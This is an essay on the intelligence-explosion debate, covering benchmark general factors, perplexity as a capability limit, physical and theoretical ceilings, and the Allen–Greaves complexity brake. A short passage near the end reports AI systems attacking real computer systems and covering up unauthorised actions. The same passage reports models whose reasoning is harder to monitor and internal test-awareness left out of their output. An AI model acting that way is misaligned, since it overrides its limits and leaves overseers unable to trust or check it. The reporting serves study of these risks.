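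A common scale could also help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but they also got false alarms in 38 percent of the runs with no change. In real data, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in progress to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

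### How much comes from size and compute

A simple explanation for the general factor is that some models are bigger than others. More training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, tends to improve all abilities at once, so scores on different tests will be correlated across a sample of large and small models, regardless of how the models work internally.

Size seems to account for much of the variation between models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study by Burnell and colleagues, who found three correlated factors instead of one. The largest, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Squaring that correlation gives about one half, so size could account for about half of the variation in that factor.

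Krakauer tried a related correction, removing the trend in scores by release date. Later models are generally larger and better trained, and release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each test. The first factor still explained 77 percent of the remaining variance, compared with 90 percent before the correction, so it can't be only a result of newer models being better at everything. Differences in training compute could still explain it, because developers often release a large model and a small one at the same time. A direct test would remove the effect of training compute, but the leading developers mostly keep those figures secret.

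Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. They base this on three families of Meta's Llama models for which the compute is known and the training recipe stays the same within each family. The best models were observed to improve by 0.55 units a year, and the same researchers estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. The plausible range for the contribution from algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute may account for most of the improvement or very little of it.

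If compute turns out to be the main common cause, it would lend some support to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because buying more chips would improve many abilities together. But compute comes from outside the model, so a general factor that results from it gives no reason to think that a machine that gets better at programming will therefore get better at planning experiments.

### Strong at proofs, weaker at freelance work

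In 2026, AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures but still failed at most of the ordinary paid work in the Remote Labor Index. This test, run by the Center for AI Safety, gives AI agents real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, product design and video animation. Human reviewers compare the results with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to the same announcement, the model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, called the model "jagged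 AGI".

Such an uneven profile is compatible with a general factor. The first step of the calculation subtracts each test's average, which removes any weakness that all models share. If every image score in the invented table were 35 points lower, the correlations and the 78 percent would be the same. A general factor means that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at another. When Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a strange intelligence, they are comparing its abilities with human skill, which a general factor does not measure.

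The contrast also comes partly from how results are scored. One successful attempt is enough to settle a conjecture, and nobody counts the failures. The freelance index counts every project, including many that depend on visual work, for which training on text is poor preparation.

The weak side has risen very fast. When the index began in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 percent. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent on 1 July 2026. In November the figure was 41.3 percent. That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but multiples of a small percentage exaggerate progress, and the S-shaped curve gives a fairer picture. On that curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds (successes per failure) by equal factors, so going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much improvement as going from 33 to 50.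 The odds rose by roughly 28 percent a month up to July and 35 percent a month after that. Progress has been quick and fairly steady, and it may have accelerated slightly, though three points can't establish that.

How fast this score rose matters more to the single-quantity assumption than the gap between the two scores. It rose while mathematics performance was also improving. A critic who thinks machines will remain very poor at some tasks while excelling at others would have expected it to stay very low. We can't tell from the scores whether one common cause raised both or developers worked hard on each.

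### Perplexity as a single yardstick

Whether one number can measure intelligence became a practical question in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits on their models' capabilities and base those limits partly on perplexity.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model did as well as if it had narrowed every choice to two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for solving problems and behaving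 as its makers want.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge body of data. If so, progress in prediction is progress in general ability. OpenAI published the loss, a measure of prediction error, for 13 of its models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The test dataset is small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement.

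Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using loss as a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that loss is easy to game and that capping it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

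OpenAI's models support the first complaint. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap is 0.74 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, more than a year's progress for the best models. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so perplexity alone would have shown almost none of the progress between them.

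Developers could game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones are possible. Comparing companies is awkward even when they are all honest. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens and lowers the perplexity per token. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal and expect that an outside body could make a shared test fairly easily.

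The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own measure. But their views have different implications for the single quantity. Pachocki makes a claim about causes, whereas factor analysis cannot identify causes. If one process of prediction contributes to most other abilities, the explosion argument has something like the single variable it needs, along with a unit for measuring it. How useful that variable would be is much less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, so even with a reliable measure, we could not infer what a machine with a lower loss could do.

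Kaplan's case requires at least two quantities, one for what a model learns by prediction and another for what reinforcement learning adds, so it gives only a partial order of models. But two quantities are far fewer than the many kinds of thinking that Kevin Kelly says nobody can rank. The gains from reinforcement learning were also broad enough to raise an index built from dozens of benchmarks. The evidence fits a strong general tendency with a few smaller dimensions, at least for the models and tests tried so far.

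## Limits on how far intelligence can grow

Abilities that rise together may still stop rising at some point. The explosion argument requires only that any limit on intelligence lie far above the human level, since Good did not say that machines would go on improving forever. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel note in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that Good's idea had more to do with how an explosion begins than with how far it goes.

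In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake of treating any limit as a reassurance "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, he writes, but a fire-resistant suit won't save anyone near one. A sceptic who appeals to a limit therefore has to show both that the limit exists and that it is low.

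In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord lists several ceilings that a self-improving system might hit long before it became an ideal reasoner. Silicon chips may be much worse than the best possible computers, and neural networks much worse than the best possible algorithms. The available training data may leave out whole areas of knowledge, or the first system may have a flaw that its successors inherit. If such limits apply, two intelligence explosions could end at quite different levels.

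### Speed, energy and heat

No signal travels faster than light, and every computation uses energy and gives off heat. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) cites many physicists and computer scientists who have studied such limits. He replies that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice, and some rough arithmetic supports him.

The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

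The heat that computation must release also leaves plenty of room for intelligence to grow. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum would be enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. Even if we take the higher estimate and suppose that each operation erases 100 bits, a perfectly efficient machine could do about 7,000 times as many operations as a brain on the same power. Machines can also use more power than a brain does. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much as five million brains.

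The supply of energy eventually runs out. Ord points out that our sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. But Hutter thinks that turning just one planet into the best possible computer would change the world enough that we could reasonably call the result a singularity.

Other physical constraints limit how fast intelligence can rise but not how high. Ord's main example is the minimum time between generations of machines. If each generation multiplied capability by a fixed factor, and the time per generation fell until it reached that minimum, growth would be faster than exponential while the time was falling and exponential after that. Growth would level off only when capability neared a ceiling.

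### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

Hutter argues that a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, could happen without an intelligence explosion. To show this, he imagines a society of minds that run as software in a simulated world.

If faster computers speed up simulated minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, because their clocks speed up as much as their thoughts. If they could see the real world, it would appear to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, the real world would appear to come to a halt, because their endless future would fit into a finite amount of our time.

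Outside observers would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up. Hutter adds that the society's members would have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. The outsiders might see only a strange physical process, with no sign that it was intelligent. Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither they nor the society's members observe one.

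This puzzle depends on the society being sealed off and speeding up uniformly. A machine that designs drugs or chips for use in our world speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, though it gets less new information per hour of thought. People outside could judge it by its results even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson responds in *Hutter on Singularity* that outsiders have watched faster societies before, when foragers lived alongside farmers and farmers alongside industrial cities.

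The line between speed and intelligence is also blurry. Yampolskiy gives the example of the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech, though a much faster version of the same chip could do it. When a task has a deadline, speed alone can determine whether a system succeeds. Hutter grants that the boundary is hard to draw, but notes that extra computing power helps only if the algorithm uses it well. Many learning algorithms stop improving well short of the best possible performance, however much computing power they have.

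### A measure with a maximum

Some limits follow from how we define intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure, which Hoel cited, has such a limit. They state it as a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
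- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
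- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that did perfectly in the most complex environment and got nothing in the others would score 0.125. A generalist that got half the reward in every environment would score about 0.44, and a perfect agent would score 0.875. The real sum has infinitely many terms, but the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is the chess computer Deep Blue, which would score lower than a very simple program that can learn a little in almost any environment.

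The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter. It considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI, and real machines could approach the maximum score but never reach it.

Hutter takes seriously the possibility that this rules out an intelligence explosion. It would do so in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn and a faster player then gains nothing. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play would take so much computing that players can keep improving without ever reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit.

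The maximum of 1 comes from the scoring rule, like the 100 percent maximum in an exam. It does not show how much room for improvement is left, because equal steps on the scale need not be equally important. Ord compares reliability with the time between failures. A system that makes one mistake in every 100 tasks is 99 percent reliable, and a system that makes one in 10,000 is 99.99 percent reliable. The second system's reliability is less than one percentage point higher, but its time between failures is a hundred times longer. A perfect system's time between failures would be infinite, but only at that kind of task, so an infinite score on one scale would not prove unlimited intelligence either.

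Legg and Hutter's weights make small differences in score especially hard to interpret. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A machine could become far better at long, intricate projects and hardly raise its score. The paper also objects that the weights depend on which computer runs the programs that define K.

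Nobody can work out how people score on the universal intelligence measure, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Hutter suspects that people are far from the highest possible intelligence. We are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series ends with us. But he admits he cannot rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving goals.

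François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, suggests something closer to that view. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising that ratio to making a ball rounder, where at some point further work hardly matters. However, the existence of a best possible ratio is not evidence that people are near it. Even if people convert experience into skill almost perfectly, a machine that did so equally well with a million times as much experience would end up with far more skill.

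### What data and computation allow

Benthall, a researcher at Berkeley, looked for a limit in one essential part of intelligence, the ability to predict. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's idea of recalcitrance, which is how strongly a system resists efforts to make it more intelligent. He models a predictor with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

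P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before the data D are observed. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable they are overall. The result, P(H|D), is the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, and it lands heads three times. The probability that it has two heads is then 8/9. No cleverer algorithm can get more certainty than that without more tosses.

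Benthall identifies four ways to predict better and a limit on what self-modification can achieve in each.

| Way to improve | Limit |
|---|---|
| Calculate the theorem more accurately | Nothing beats a perfect calculation |
| Calculate it faster | The speed of the hardware |
| Start from a better prior | An agent cannot intelligently choose beliefs that don't come from data |
| Get better data | No fixed limit, but the data have to come from outside |

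Benthall concludes that a machine cannot cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own software. It would also have to acquire hardware and data, which might become harder to find over time. So he thinks public policy should focus more on who controls data and computers. Despite the paper's subtitle, *Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument*, he says his case is "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

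When Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* online, a commenter replied that he had shown only that improvement must stop somewhere, which hardly anybody denies. The dispute is about the range just above human ability, so a limit far beyond that range is irrelevant. The objection is correct, because although a perfect calculation cannot be made more accurate, Benthall does not estimate how far people or machines are from one now.

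Another commenter argued that the model omits the difficult part of reasoning. If thinking were only repeated use of Bayes' theorem, people would differ only in their speed and in what they had seen. But nobody can apply the theorem exactly to a complicated situation, and much of intelligence consists of finding good approximations with little memory and little data. A system can also learn useful priors from earlier experience, so they are not just luck. The commenter added that recalcitrance would prevent an explosion only if it rose at least in proportion to intelligence in the relevant range, and that Benthall gives little evidence that it does.

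Benthall's point about data has held up better. The same commenter expected an early machine with internet access to have more data than it could use. But Ord more recently judged that the available data lack a lot of information about many fields, especially knowledge that people don't put into words. He added that performance may level off where a computer cannot check the answers.

Some things are hard to predict however good the algorithm is. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless. If errors doubled every two days, each extra week of useful forecast would require measuring today's weather about 11 times more precisely. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that this kind of uncertainty places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions.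 Sotala accepts that such limits are real and that no machine could plan for every contingency in advance. But a machine might not need to, just as an expert chess player cannot calculate a whole game from the first move but still beats a novice by responding better to each position.

### Whether intelligence can rise on its own

In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes from the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He also points out that people with exceptionally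 high IQs do not take over the world, and concludes that our environment, not our brains, currently holds us back.

Yudkowsky replies that everybody agrees a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but that this doesn't mean it needs much experience or a long time to gain it. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. This is good evidence that people had not reached the limit in Go, but weaker evidence about biology or politics, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly but not a living cell or a government.

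He also rejects Chollet's claim that human intelligence is specialised for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. Some methods solve a much wider range of problems than others. A program that always gives a coin a 73 percent chance of heads works well only for coins with about that bias. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from past tosses, works for a coin with any fixed bias. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would estimate a one in three chance of heads on each toss. An ideal reasoner could recognise any pattern that a short program can produce. People are somewhere in the middle of this range, and their intelligence is general enough to have worked on the Moon.

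Yudkowsky usually tests arguments against superhuman intelligence by asking why they don't also prove that people can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on bodies and environments, and the cleverest chimpanzee has little more power than the others. The absence of all-powerful geniuses is weak evidence against superhuman intelligence because people vary so little. Einstein's brain, for example, was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster.

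The chimpanzee test is effective against the claim that a better brain makes no difference, but less effective against Chollet's more practical point. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real and can speed up problem solving, but expects each improvement to turn some other part of the system into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster without faster computers for their experiments, progress might be only fifty times faster, which would still be an enormous acceleration.

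Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who discussed the essay on his blog in December 2017, took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that it takes more than intelligence to change the world, and mentioned the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he disagreed about science, which he thought was accelerating because its results become tools for further research. Physics leads to better computers, for example, and computer simulations help physicists. On this view, intelligent agents keep improving their environment, so it does not hold intelligence at a fixed level. Barak expected better tools, rather than artificial geniuses, to keep accelerating progress.

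### How much room there is above people

Sotala used research on expertise to try to estimate how far human ability is from its limits. He divides expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations, which means imagining how a situation will develop. People's mental simulations are severely limited. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, a typical one includes about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory cannot hold more. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, although combining very different kinds of knowledge in one model is much harder than adding numbers to it.

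Sotala's best evidence that small improvements matter comes from Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. The organisers scored them from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for guessing fifty-fifty every time. After a year the best of them, the superforecasters, averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37, the scores they would get by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 65 and 57 percent respectively. After two years the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. Many superforecasters spent at most a few hours a day on their forecasts, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. A machine that could consider somewhat more factors might therefore predict much better.

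More intelligence may not help much with predicting political events many years ahead, even if it helps a great deal with next year's events. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts were no better than newspaper readers at these long-range predictions.

Sotala then asks whether the benefits of intelligence fade near the top of the human range. A long-running American study of more than 5,000 gifted young people suggests they don't. About 1 percent of the general population has earned a patent. Among study participants in the top 1 percent of ability, the share was 3.8 percent in the bottom quarter and 7.5 percent in the top quarter. It was 19 percent among those who had tested at the one-in-10,000 level. Gifted children may also get better schools and more encouragement, so ability may not explain the whole difference. The figures also don't cover intelligence beyond the human range.

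Sotala's argument relies on the biological limits on human intelligence. The birth canal restricts the size of the head, brains use a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and larger brains devote more of their volume to wiring. These constraints are unrelated to how useful further intelligence would be, so it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits ran out at just the level that human anatomy allows.

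Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do not meaningfully restrict what AI could do in practice, and that a machine might become a dominant power within days or weeks. The first conclusion is much better supported, since machines could be capable of far exceeding people without being able to do so quickly. AI systems have now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is direct evidence that machines can exceed human ability in mathematics. In fields where progress depends on slow experiments, the case for the first conclusion still rests mostly on Sotala's argument from coincidence.

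## The complexity brake of Paul Allen and Mark Greaves

Even if machines could become far more intelligent than humans, somebody first has to build one that does. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review, Allen and Greaves (2011) disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. They accepted that one might happen some day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming". Their central claim is about brain science, a field in which Allen had founded a research institute in 2003.

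### Three routes to the software

In a passage reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Allen and Greaves pointed out that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes how fast technology has advanced so far and is not a law of physics. Such descriptive laws "work until they don't". Much of the curve's exponential shape comes from assuming that computers will steadily become more powerful. But a singularity would also need smarter software, not just today's software running faster.

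AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) finds three possible routes to smarter software in the article. The table adds the reasons Allen and Greaves gave for not expecting any of them to succeed by 2045.

| Route | Why it would not arrive in time |
|---|---|
| Understand the brain in scientific detail | Scientists have barely begun, and the work gets harder as they learn more |
| Duplicate a brain | A copy of the structure does not show how the parts work together |
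| Create something equivalent from scratch | AI systems are brittle and cannot carry a skill from one task to another |

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves's comparison between duplicating the brain and simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer would also have to know how all the parts function together. Efforts to build intelligence from scratch had produced programs with narrow abilities. The best chess programs of 2011 could play nothing but chess, and medical programs held an immense amount of knowledge about the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

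That left the first route, and Allen and Greaves thought Kurzweil's date would require a "massive acceleration" in brain science. They expected the reverse.

### Why understanding gets harder

The complexity brake, as Allen and Greaves described it, is that scientists need more and more specialised knowledge as they study a natural system more deeply, and have to keep extending their theories in more complex ways. The theory needed to describe a brain grows as people study it, even though the brain itself does not become more complicated. Their main example, which The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, is that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among its neurons.

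Specialisation slows research because people have limited time to learn. A scientist has to learn what others have found before adding to it, so as knowledge grows, each one either trains for longer or masters a narrower part. Suppose a team wants to explain how a memory forms. One member knows the proteins at the junctions between neurons, another records electrical signals, and a third tests behaviour in mice. None of them can easily check the others' work, and a surprising result from one may force the other two to start again. Adding scientists brings in more knowledge, but it also means more people have to understand one another.

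Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had made a similar argument a year earlier by contrasting the brain with the human genome. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to decode as the first, so exponentially improving machines finished the job quickly. But according to the post, learning more about the brain reveals further levels of complexity, which offsets the exponential progress.

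Suppose scientists have done 1 percent of the known work on a problem, and the total they have done doubles every year. If the known work stays the same, they finish in less than seven years. If new questions increase the known work by half every year, they need about 16 years. If the known work doubles every year, they stay at 1 percent forever.

The last case cannot describe the brain indefinitely, because a brain is finite and there must be a limit to what there is to learn about it. The brake could still last well beyond 2045.

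Allen and Greaves's second reason for doubting a smooth exponential was that conceptual breakthroughs come at unpredictable times, and that a new theory can make researchers across a field reconsider what they thought was settled. This makes the date of a singularity uncertain but not necessarily late, because a breakthrough can also come early.

In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling extended the brake beyond neuroscience to cancer and macroeconomics, where he thought a lot of early progress had given way to much slower progress. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody had known about. Both have a point, because Newton's laws let people calculate the paths of planets and cannonballs with the same few equations, but also raised questions about the joint motion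 of three bodies that occupied mathematicians for centuries.

The brake is therefore a tendency that a good idea can interrupt. It is also an extrapolation from the history of science, so Allen and Greaves's complaint about Kurzweil's law could be made about it too.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it, and had cited only a 2001 essay.

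He agreed that his law was not a physical law but said the same of most scientific laws. The laws of thermodynamics treat each particle of a gas as moving at random, yet the gas as a whole behaves predictably. In the same way, nobody can predict a particular research project, but the price and capacity of computers follow a regular path. This defends the curve for hardware fairly well but is less convincing for the science of the mind. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of similar particles whose irregularities cancel out. If understanding the mind takes a dozen major ideas, there are far too few for their delays to average out.

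Kurzweil responded to the remark that such laws work until they don't by repeating his older argument that a new technology takes over when an existing one reaches its limit. His example was the vacuum tube, which engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking until they had to find a replacement. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, which sides mostly with Allen, interprets this as reasoning that all future problems will be solved because past ones were. That is a little unfair, as the post partly admits, but Kurzweil's example shows only that engineers found successors to one kind of component.

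Kurzweil's best argument concerns the amount of information in a brain. The science writer Matt Ridley quotes Allen's claim that evolution had "precisely shaped" every structure in the brain to do a particular thing. Kurzweil answered that if every circuit were designed separately, the brain's design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design has to fit in the genome, where he estimated it takes up only tens of millions. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so at 50 million bytes, each byte has to account for two million connections. The brain must therefore repeat patterns many times. Kurzweil cited about a billion pattern-recognition units in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

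This limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but a short recipe can still produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but centuries of study have not exhausted the game. Kurzweil also accepted that experience and learning add a great deal of information to a brain. The most prescient point in his reply was that they can do the same for an AI system.

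### Building without understanding

Kurzweil and his critics agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Kurzweil denied ever proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding how it processes information. He wanted to learn in detail how neurons and groups of neurons work, and then use those methods to speed up work on AI. In Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* ("ems" are software copies of brains), Robin Hanson noted that Kurzweil, too, did not believe in copying without understanding. In 2011 they argued largely about how fast brain science would advance, and much less about whether AI had to wait for it.

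Within days of the article's publication, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanners let us model and simulate systems we do not understand. The bird comparison is a fair reply to anyone relying on a scan that records only anatomy. It is a weaker reply if the scan also records how each part responds to its neighbours, since a simulation might then work without anybody knowing why. Hanson thought such a simulation would need far less than a description of the brain's quantum chemistry, though he still expected the work to be long and slow.

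A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, raised the simpler objection that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. A LessWrong commenter on *Humans may create human-level artificial intelligence in this century* suggested that people might create "opaque AI" before they understood general intelligence.

That is roughly what happened. Developers write a program that adjusts a language model's parameters slightly to reduce each error in predicting text. They do not write in the rules of grammar or arithmetic, or decide where in the network those rules should go. The method draws partly on biology, since the artificial neuron began in 1943 as a simplified model of a real one, but it does not require a detailed theory of the brain. Networks trained this way have since proved famous conjectures, and a single model can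 also write software and discuss tightrope walkers sensibly.

So the main reason Allen and Greaves gave for their forecast, that building intelligence requires understanding it, no longer holds. They had written that we could not create the software for a singularity "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition." They also judged the attempt to create intelligence from scratch by the brittle systems of 2011, which proved a poor guide. The forecast itself has not yet failed, since 2045 is 19 years away and AI agents still do worse than professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

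Allen and Greaves might have been less confident if they had considered the history of engineering. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of heat engines. Theory later helped engineers build much better engines, which gives their defenders some support. Trial and error may likewise have limits in AI, though it has already produced a good deal more progress than Allen and Greaves expected.

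### The networks that nobody fully understands

The rest of the argument, that complex systems take a long time to understand, has held up better. Neural networks are a new example of such a system, and researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to explain them.

These networks should be much easier to study than brains. A researcher can read every number in a network, run it twice on the same input, and switch off any part to see what changes. Still, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's interpretability research, calls it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Kurzweil's argument from the genome has a close parallel here, since the program that trains a model is tiny compared with the finished network, but people can understand the program thoroughly without understanding what it produces.

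Two leading teams have turned away from trying to explain models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his group at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering models to work it could test on existing ones. He drew on an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested, in which adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

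A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and show how these interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team was now giving more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

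Difficulty was only one reason for the change of priorities. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers did not allow, and somebody had to find out why. A team may put off a long project for more urgent work, so the change is weaker evidence for the brake than it first appears.

Lindsey's concern about newer models fits the brake better. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability researchers may have to start again with a new model that is harder to read, while neuroscientists study an organ that stays much the same for thousands of years.

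Partial understanding has been easier to achieve. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description probably contained much of the information. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

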